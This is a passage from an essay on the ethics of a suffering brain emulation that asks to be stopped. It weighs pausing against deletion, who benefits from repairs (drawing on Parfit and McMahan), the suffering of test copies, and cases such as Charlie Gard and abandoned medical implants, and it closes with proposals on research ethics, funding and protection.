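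California's definition also required death to be irreversible. Donaldson accepted in his complaint that he would be legally dead once preserved, but a paused emulation that its makers could restart would not be dead under that definition. A law that treated stopping an emulation as killing might therefore place no limits on pausing one. The company could then store an instance against its will without permission, even though it would need permission to stop the instance permanently at its own request.

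Donaldson's doctors had expected him to die by August 1993, but his cancer went into remission, and he was cryopreserved in 2006. If he had won his case in 1990, he might have lost some sixteen years of life. His experience is a reason to be cautious about giving up good years because of a bad prognosis, but it is less relevant to somebody in constant agony.

### Proposals to store digital minds

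In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that developers store digital minds as a general precaution, so that somebody can restore them later. They also warn against simply applying human norms to beings whose nature may be very different.

In a modest example that already exists, the AI company Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are less than a snapshot because they don't record what was happening in any particular conversation.

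Storage is a sensible default for a mind that has expressed no wishes, or that might want to be restored, because its makers can still act if they later discover that they misjudged it. But the instance in pain has expressed a wish, and storing it creates risks that deletion would avoid.

### The case against a compulsory pause

A company may not be able to keep a snapshot safe until the emulation can be repaired. Cryonics organisations have already had this problem. James Bedford was preserved in 1967. The organisation that first took charge of his body no longer exists, and another now looks after it. In the 1970s a Californian cryonics society ran short of money and let nine bodies thaw.

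Misuse of the snapshot could badly harm an instance that wanted to be deleted, though accidental loss wouldn't. Hackers might steal the snapshot, or creditors might sell it if the company went bankrupt. Anyone who ran a thousand copies for a day would cause nearly three years of agony in total. The company can encrypt the snapshot and limit access, but only deleting every copy would remove the risk.

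The instance might also wake up in the same pain. To find out whether a repair has worked, engineers have to run an emulation that will suffer if the repair has failed. If each attempt has a chance *q* of success, they should expect (1 − *q*)/*q* failures before the first success, or nine failures at a 10 percent chance. Those nine failures add up to an hour and a half of pain if engineers can recognise each one within ten minutes, or about nine weeks if the pain takes a week to build up again.

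Careful testing can reduce this risk. Engineers could monitor the pain system and halt the emulation automatically within seconds of a bad sign. They could also wait for a repair that had worked in another emulation. But an instance that has heard years of optimistic forecasts may reasonably doubt that they will wait that long. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees recognise that fear of future suffering can help make a patient's present suffering unbearable. An instance told that it will be paused and perhaps restarted may spend its last hours before the pause dreading the restart.

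Finally, people the instance has never met would decide when and why to wake it. Minerva and Sandberg describe cryothanasia as a "radical surrender of control to future generations", and suspect that this may be why many people don't sign up for cryonics. The engineers who made the promises could have retired or died. Their successors might lower the standard for a successful repair, or restart the instance because museum staff wanted to talk to it. They might also do nothing, since a paused instance can't complain and costs little to store. As with slow running, everybody it knew might be dead by the time it woke.

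None of these dangers is certain, and a company could greatly reduce most of them. They are still drawbacks of pausing, even though the emulation does not suffer while paused. A Dutch doctor would judge such drawbacks largely from the patient's point of view.

### Pausing on conditions

Dutch patients can agree with their doctor, before being sedated, on circumstances in which their consent to sedation will end and the doctor will perform euthanasia, such as when the patient still shows signs of suffering or is taking longer to die than they wished. The doctor must consult an independent doctor before the sedation starts.

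An instance could accept a pause in the same way. It might let the company restart it only to test a repair that had already kept another emulation free of pain for a year, and only if the test would stop automatically if the pain returned. It could require the company to delete every copy if there was no such repair after thirty years, or as soon as the company lost control of any copy. It could also name somebody outside the company to hold the decryption key, so that nobody could restart it without that person's agreement.

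Terms like these would meet many of the objections, and some instances that would otherwise ask to be stopped for good might accept a pause on these terms. The terms would have to be enforceable, because a paused instance can't protest if the company breaks its word. If the company refused to be bound by them, the instance would have a good reason to turn the pause down.

If the company agreed and the instance still said no, the dispute would be narrower. Suppose the repair has been tested, an outside body controls the snapshot, and the instance will feel nothing until it wakes without pain. Someone who thinks assisted death must benefit the person would probably call this a reasonable alternative to death. Someone who thinks a competent choice is enough would let the instance refuse, as the Jehovah's Witness could refuse blood that might save her life.

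## Who suffers during the wait and who benefits from the repair

A company that asks an emulation to wait for a repair will usually tell it that the wait is for its own good. People accept painful treatment for that reason, since the patient who has the operation is also the one who recovers. An emulation can't count on being the one that benefits. Depending on the kind of repair, the pain-free emulation may remember the wait, remember none of it, or be a new one that was never in pain.

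### Which being the repair helps

An instance that is patched in place carries on with all its memories. If it waited three years in pain, it remembers those years and can enjoy whatever comes next, much like a patient who recovers.

In a rollback, the engineers restart an earlier snapshot. Suppose they took one in January, a bad update caused the pain in February, and they found the repair three years later. The restarted emulation remembers nothing after January. It has a healthy life ahead of it, but it didn't benefit from the three years of pain, because it would have had the same life if the company had stopped the suffering instance in February and kept only the January snapshot.

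A re-scan produces a new instance with the source brain's memories and no experience of the fault. The old instance stays in pain unless somebody stops running it, and it gains nothing from having waited. A fill-in that supplies an average value for one pain setting helps the instance that receives it. But if the engineers replace half of that instance's memories with typical ones, it is doubtful whether the instance that recovers is the one that suffered.

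| Repair | Who remembers the wait | Who lives without pain afterwards | Does keeping the instance running help that being? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in place | The repaired instance | The same instance | Only if it values something it lived through |
| Rollback | Nobody | An emulation restarted from before the wait | No |
| Re-scan | Only the old instance | A new instance | No |
| Fill-in | Usually the repaired instance, if the engineers patch it while it keeps its memories | The same instance, or partly somebody else | As for the patch or restart it goes with |

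A rollback requires an old snapshot, and a re-scan requires some tissue. Neither requires the instance that is in pain, so the company could stop that instance now, delete its present state, and still give the later emulation everything it would have had. A patch in place requires the present state, but the instance can be patched while paused.

To find the fault, the engineers may still need to watch the instance run. That can be a good reason not to pause it, but it makes the instance a research subject as well as a patient.

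### Parfit on survival

These answers rely on an everyday idea of what makes someone the same person over time. Many philosophers instead use psychological continuity, which makes a later person the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character connect them. A patched instance easily passes this test. After a rollback, the restarted emulation is continuous with the instance as it was in January, but the memories and other psychological changes from the three years since then do not carry over.

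Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, goes further and argues that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Yet he thinks it would be a mistake to regard this as death, since his relation to each of them contains everything needed for survival. He concludes that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever its cause, which he calls Relation R.

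One of Parfit's examples closely resembles a rollback. Some sleeping pills erase memories of the time just before sleep. Parfit had taken such pills, and he once found a letter to himself under his razor that he couldn't remember writing. He says he was on a psychological branch-line during the lost half-hour, because nobody would later remember what he thought or did in it.

In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a scanner makes a replica of him on Mars but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. Parfit claims that his relation to the replica contains almost everything that matters, because the two lives overlap so briefly. If the replica had been living its own life for forty years, he thinks the relation would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. He gives no dividing line between a few days and forty years.

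On this view, an instance has little to fear from a rollback that erases an afternoon. A rollback that erases four years is a much greater loss, but far from a total one. If engineers restarted an emulation of a fifty-year-old from its first snapshot, the new instance would still share fifty years of memories with the old one. So would a re-scan, and because Parfit thinks the cause of this connection doesn't matter, the old instance should care about both in much the same way. It therefore has more reason to welcome a re-scan than most people would expect.

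A fill-in is like another of Parfit's examples, a range of possible operations, each replacing more of a person's cells and psychological features than the last. He thinks the question "Will that be me?" is empty in the middle of the range, because someone who knows exactly what the surgeons will replace already knows everything about the outcome. If he is right, an instance facing a large fill-in would do better to ask which of its memories and attachments will remain.

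Parfit's view gives the company less support than it might hope. If a snapshot preserves most of what matters, stopping the present instance is also less bad for it, so the company could stop it now and restart the snapshot once the repair is ready. The instance might object that it asked never to run again, but the emulation in the January snapshot never made that request and was never in pain. Even if the two are the same person, it is hard to say whether the later instance can refuse on the earlier one's behalf.

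Parfit also found the view hard to accept. In *A Response* (1987), he admits that in the Branch-Line Case he would find it far easier to believe that what matters is that soon nobody alive will be him. He writes that most people would think the prospect nearly as bad as ordinary death. So it isn't unreasonable for an instance to take no comfort in the thought of its successor.

*Fission, sameness, and survival* raises a problem with Parfit's theory itself, which is that Relation R also holds between the two people who result from copying. In a repair test, one copy is patched and the other is still in agony. They were identical a moment ago, so they are very closely related in Parfit's sense. But it would be absurd to tell the suffering copy that it has nearly everything it could want because the other one feels fine. Parfit could reply that Relation R concerns what makes survival worth having,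 and that being closely related to someone comfortable doesn't relieve the suffering copy's pain.

### McMahan on interests

Jeff McMahan agrees with Parfit that identity isn't the basis of rational concern for one's own future, but in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* he sets stricter limits on that concern. He counts two mental states as connected only if they belong to the same working brain matter. If somebody destroyed his body and made a perfect replica, he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to the replica. On this view, an old instance would have no stake of its own in a re-scan.

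McMahan's account is harder to apply to the other repairs, because an emulation has no brain matter and his essay isn't about emulations. If the computer hardware plays the role of brain matter, moving an instance to a new server would be as bad for it as being replaced by a replica would be for a person. If the program has to run without a break for the instance to survive, even a pause might end the instance. McMahan allows for gaps in consciousness during a human life, since an unconscious brain can keep its capacity for consciousness, but it isn't obvious whether a file on a disk has such a capacity.

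The rest of the theory doesn't depend on that puzzle. As in the model of the wait, a future good matters less to someone only weakly connected to the self who will enjoy it. McMahan adds that even a very weak connection gives a person a self-interested reason to care about extreme suffering in the near future. He thinks it would be rational to fear torture that came immediately after his whole psychology was erased. The same weak connection would give him little or no reason to look forward to distant benefits.

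An instance of an emulation is closely connected to the self who will suffer next week, but perhaps only weakly to the one who would enjoy life after twenty years of agony. This counts against making it wait a long time for repair.

The company might point out that a repaired emulation would be glad that nobody had stopped it. McMahan's example of a pregnant woman who carelessly causes her child to have spina bifida, a spinal defect, weakens this argument. The child grows up with a partner, friends and projects that she would never have had without the condition, and she may rationally prefer her actual life to the healthier one she missed. McMahan still thinks the mother's action was clearly objectionable. Likewise, an emulation's being glad to exist after a repair doesn't show that the wait served the interests it had when it asked to stop.

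He also treats benefits and harms differently. He thinks there is stronger reason to give an existing person twenty more good years than to create a new person who will live twenty years longer than another would have. With severe suffering, it seems to matter much less whether the victim already exists. If that is right, the happiness of a future re-scan is a rather weak reason to make the present instance wait, while the agony of a test copy the engineers create tomorrow counts nearly as much as that of the instance they already have.

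### Later emulations, engineers and funders

Even if the instance never recovers, others may gain a great deal from its wait. If the modellers used one poor rule for every pain pathway, an instance that helps them find the error could spare all later emulations the same pain. The engineers would learn which details of the brain matter and could publish their findings. The investors would have a working product. Relatives of the source person might get back somebody they had lost.

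Suppose one instance spends five years in agony while a company searches for a repair, and the repair then spares a thousand later emulations a year of pain each. Someone who simply adds up the suffering will judge the search worthwhile. Most people would approve if the instance had volunteered and object if the company had forced it. They might also ask whether the company's investors, who would profit from the discovery, were willing to bear any of the burden.

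When a company says "We are close to a repair," it may mean a repair for the suffering instance or a better way of making the next one, and it can confuse the two without meaning to mislead anyone. The instance should be able to find out which is meant. If the engineers expect only to build a better emulation from a new brain, they should tell the instance that they are asking it to make a sacrifice for others.

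### Emma and the test copies

The search for a repair can itself cause suffering. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds a brain emulation named Emma in 2080. She begins as a composite, with many of her settings averaged over scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is too disordered for her to have clear beliefs or desires.

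The engineers improve her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis and plausibly has sensations and emotions. She begins to think coherently after about another million years. OpenMind then spends about ten million subjective years, just under two calendar years, testing and adjusting her goals. When her thoughts displease the engineers, the process repeatedly induces stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having those thoughts. Finally, the company tests groups of copies for about ten billion subjective years.

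Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including deception, confinement and the infliction of suffering. They chose the story to collect these wrongs in one place, and they say it isn't a forecast. They mainly criticize the effort to make an emulation safe and useful. A company that only wanted to repair a pain pathway would have no reason to do most of what OpenMind does. It would also start from one person's brain instead of an average of thousands, so it might need far less trial and error.

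Engineers who try to repair an emulation by changing a setting to see what happens may put it into a state that no human brain has ever been in. Bradley and Saad doubt that neuroscientists could reliably tell whether it was suffering in that state. They also note that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which isn't always the same as preventing suffering.

Nobody knows whether such a disordered emulation would feel anything, and Sandberg took a very abnormal pattern of activity as some evidence that it wouldn't. Despite such doubts, Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's below 1 percent. They argue that even at 1 percent, the company would have to justify the risk, given how long she runs and how many copies there are.

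Suffering can also add up quickly in an ordinary repair programme. Suppose engineers have 200 ideas for a patch, and only the last one works. They test each idea on one copy for a subjective week and run an unpatched copy beside it for comparison. If the failed patches bring no relief, the tests cause 399 weeks of agony, or nearly eight years, none of it in the instance they are trying to help. If the software always behaves the same way in the same conditions, the engineers could run the unpatched copy once and reuse the record, which would halve the total. Stopping each test at the first clear sign of pain would reduce the total much further.

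Bradley and Saad argue that a company can't make up for all this with the successful emulation's happiness, because compensation "does not transfer across lives". If somebody steals from you, their giving a stranger a generous gift doesn't put it right. Even if later happiness can make up for earlier pain within a single life, the deleted test copies have no later happiness.

An emulation might volunteer its own copies to suffer. In his interview with Live Science, Sandberg left open whether an emulation may agree to a very painful or even lethal experiment if someone then deletes the suffering copy and restores a backup. He said current views on self-experimentation rule this out, but views on acceptable risk have changed before. He described losing only the memories since the last backup as a "partial death" that seems less bad than an ordinary one.

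Every copy would remember agreeing to the test, but the instance that agreed had only imagined what the copy has to live through. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma, whose consent at one stage doesn't guarantee her consent at another. Each copy should therefore be able to end its own test. This would rule out some of the experiments engineers might most want to run, such as leaving an unpatched copy in pain for months to see how it changes.

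Deleting the copies afterwards is also a problem. Bradley and Saad think that deleting a coherent copy plausibly kills a person. They suggest that OpenMind's most promising defence is that the other harms make continued existence worse for these copies than destruction. A repair company might well give the same defence. But if it deletes hundreds of suffering copies because their lives are too bad to continue, it can hardly insist that the original instance, in exactly the same condition, has to go on.

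### Charlie Gard

In 2017 the English courts had to decide whether doctors could try an unproven treatment on a patient who might suffer from it without benefiting. Charlie Gard was a baby with a rare inherited disease that deprives cells of energy, and he depended on a ventilator. His parents had found a professor in the United States willing to try nucleoside therapy, and they raised £1.3 million to pay for it. They accepted that Charlie's life wasn't worth sustaining as it was, but believed the treatment offered hope. In February Great Ormond Street Hospital asked the High Court for permission to withdraw ventilation and give him palliative care.

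According to the case digest *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates and Others*, nobody had ever treated Charlie's form of the disease with the therapy, although some patients with a different form had benefited. The judge found that Charlie's brain damage was almost entirely irreversible. According to the UK Supreme Court, he also found it likely, though not certain, that Charlie was in pain. The European Court of Human Rights (2017) quotes the judge's conclusion that the potential benefit of treatment would be "zero".

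The judge acknowledged that medical science might learn something from the experiment. That wasn't enough, because an experiment couldn't be in Charlie's interests unless it offered some prospect of benefit to him.

The parents lost in the High Court in April and in the Court of Appeal in May. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal on 8 June, and the European judges endorsed the British decisions on 27 June. The Transparency Project reports that the hospital itself went back to court on 7 July because of claims of new evidence about the treatment. Further tests then showed Charlie was beyond help even from experimental treatment, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judge in Charlie Gard case confirms decision*, and his parents stopped opposing the hospital. He died on 28 July, after doctors withdrew the ventilator.

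The judge's distinction between a benefit to science and a benefit to the patient is useful here, because under it a company couldn't justify an instance's wait by showing that later emulations would benefit. The July hearing is also a good precedent, because the court reconsidered the case when somebody claimed that the patient's prospects had changed, and new tests settled the matter within weeks.

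Otherwise the cases are very different. Charlie couldn't express a wish, so a judge had to decide what was best for him, while the instance is competent and has made its request. Charlie's parents wanted treatment because they loved him, and the hospital wanted to stop, whereas the company that wants to continue may profit from doing so. The therapy couldn't have reversed Charlie's brain damage, but a good patch might remove the instance's fault completely. A judge who looked only at best interests could accept everything in the Gard ruling and still order the instance to wait.

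### Implants without a maker

The Gard courts could assume that a hospital would look after Charlie for as long as he lived, but patients who depend on one company's technology can't always count on continued support. Second Sight, an American company, made the Argus II, which gives some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sends signals to electrodes on the retina. American regulators approved it in 2013, and more than 350 people received Second Sight's implants.

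Second Sight stopped making the device in 2019 to focus on a brain implant, and in 2020 it laid off most of its staff and nearly went out of business. In 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* reported that Second Sight's patients had been left without reliable repairs or replacement parts. One of them, Ross Doerr, had been looking forward to a software upgrade that would improve his vision, but his therapist, who had just lost her job, told him it wasn't coming. The company merged with another later in 2022, and its successor kept developing the brain implant.

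Autonomic Technologies made an implant for cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known. More than 700 people had one when the company collapsed in 2019. One German user, an electrical engineer by training, has kept his implant working by repairing the equipment himself.

In both cases, patients had relied on future support that only the maker could give. The promise of an upgrade for Doerr is particularly close to the promise of a later repair. The company may have been sincere, but it had set aside no money to keep its promise if its plans changed.

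The comparison understates the instance's dependence. An implant user whose device fails still has a body, other doctors and a life outside the company. Someone with cluster headaches can go back to drugs, even if they work less well, and a surgeon can sometimes remove a dead implant. The instance can't open its own control unit, and it stops if the company's computers stop. Bankruptcy might therefore end the instance's pain, although it brought the headache patients' pain back. The instance has most to fear from a new owner who keeps it running but has no engineers to repair it.

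### What researchers owe their subjects

Research ethics has rules for people who take risks partly for the benefit of others. None covers emulations, but they address three problems the instance also has: leaving the study, getting help for injuries, and getting care after the study ends.

The Nuremberg Code comes from the 1947 judgment on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. It lets human subjects end an experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, participants can withdraw at any time without reprisal, and the search for knowledge can never take precedence over their rights and interests.

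A human volunteer can withdraw from a study by going home, but the instance exists only on the company's computers. If it withdraws, the engineers should at least stop experimenting on it and stop making test copies, and the company should continue to care for it. Many biobanks also destroy a donor's remaining samples on request, and a snapshot seems at least as personal as a blood sample.

Whether withdrawal includes being stopped depends on the experiment. If it is a set of tests, the instance can leave them and keep running. But the first human emulations would themselves be experiments, and they might be able to end the experiment only by ceasing to run. A company could fairly say that this stretches the Nuremberg rule, because the judges were thinking of people who would go on living. It would still have to explain why a subject who finds the experiment unbearable must remain in it.

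The Declaration of Helsinki also requires treatment and compensation for people whom research has harmed. American federal rules are weaker. In studies with more than minimal risk, researchers must tell participants whether compensation or treatment is available, but they don't have to provide either. The stronger standard seems right for an emulation. A human volunteer can weigh the risk of an uncompensated injury before joining. The instance may remember the source person agreeing to the scan, but that person could hardly have imagined this particular pain.

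Before a trial begins, the Declaration requires sponsors and researchers to arrange for participants to have access afterward to any treatment that helped them and that they still need. Second Sight's patients show why the timing matters, since a company already in financial trouble cannot start setting money aside for its former customers.

### Who should pay

The company should have to pay for pain relief even if nobody proves that a modeller was careless, because the company chose to run an untested emulation. Before the first instance starts, it should put the money for relief, secure storage and independent advice in a trust that creditors can't reach.

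Paying for the repair is less straightforward, because a cure may take decades and benefit many others. One possible model is the American fund for people injured by vaccines. Since 1988, a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented has paid for their compensation, so the people who benefit from vaccines support the few who are harmed. A similar charge on later emulations could pay for research into the faults of the early ones. Investors who profited from the early work could also contribute. The company should still provide the first money, since there may never be later emulations to tax.

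A company could also owe a fixed sum for each subjective day that an instance spends in pain, which would give it a reason to repair the fault quickly or offer to pause the instance. But it could avoid the charge by persuading the instance to ask to be stopped. A regulator could remove that incentive by requiring the company to pay the rest of its planned repair budget into a common fund for similar faults, whether or not the instance is still running. Somebody outside the company should be able to demand an explanation whenever it misses a repair deadline or moves engineers to other work.

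Money has limited value to someone in constant agony, though the instance might spend it on a second team of engineers or leave it to the source person's family. The company might prefer to pay the repaired emulation. That would be reasonable if the original instance were patched in place, but an emulation made from a re-scan never experienced the pain. Parfit's 1987 paper describes a replica, Backup, whom a judge convicts of a crime that Parfit committed before Backup existed. Parfit expects most people to side with Backup. If a replica shouldn't inherit the original's guilt, it is hard to see why the company could settle its debt to the old instance by paying the new one. The old instance should decide whether the new one inherits the money.

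### Chomanski's protection agencies

Somebody has to enforce all these duties, which Chomanski thinks is mainly a problem of designing institutions. In his thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a human life. The child will carry a hidden device with which Balthasar can change its moods and intelligence or kill it. Accepting is permissible in a world where everybody always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. The real world is in between, so whether anyone may create such a vulnerable being depends largely on what will stop people from abusing their power over it.

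The obvious protections are to license the makers, inspect their work and punish abuse. Chomanski agrees that some protections of this kind are necessary, but he doubts that one central authority would provide them well, because its officials would also be self-interested and sometimes ignorant. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He also notes that there is little solid evidence that review boards, which approve research on humans, protect the participants.

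He proposes competition instead. Emulations could earn money, hire agencies to protect them, and leave an agency that served them badly. They might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. Each protector would then have a selfish reason to look after them, and rival agencies would have a reason to look for emulations whose protectors were failing them.

Under this arrangement, the emulations that most need protection would be the worst customers. Chomanski assumes that emulations can do valuable work, but an instance in constant agony may earn nothing. It also can't talk to an agency, let alone move to another one, unless the company connects it. Competition could harm these emulations too, as Chomanski partly admits when he worries that jurisdictions might narrow their definition of abuse to attract research.

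Two of his other suggestions would help more. He notes that if an emulation is the same person as its source, people could hire an agency before the scan. This could work even if the emulation is a new person, provided the source pays in advance and the contract names the emulation as the one to protect. For emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, he would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. An instance that is too ill to earn, or that the company has cut off, needs the same help. Outsiders would still have to know that it exists and is in pain, which would require compulsory registration and inspection, probably by a public authority.
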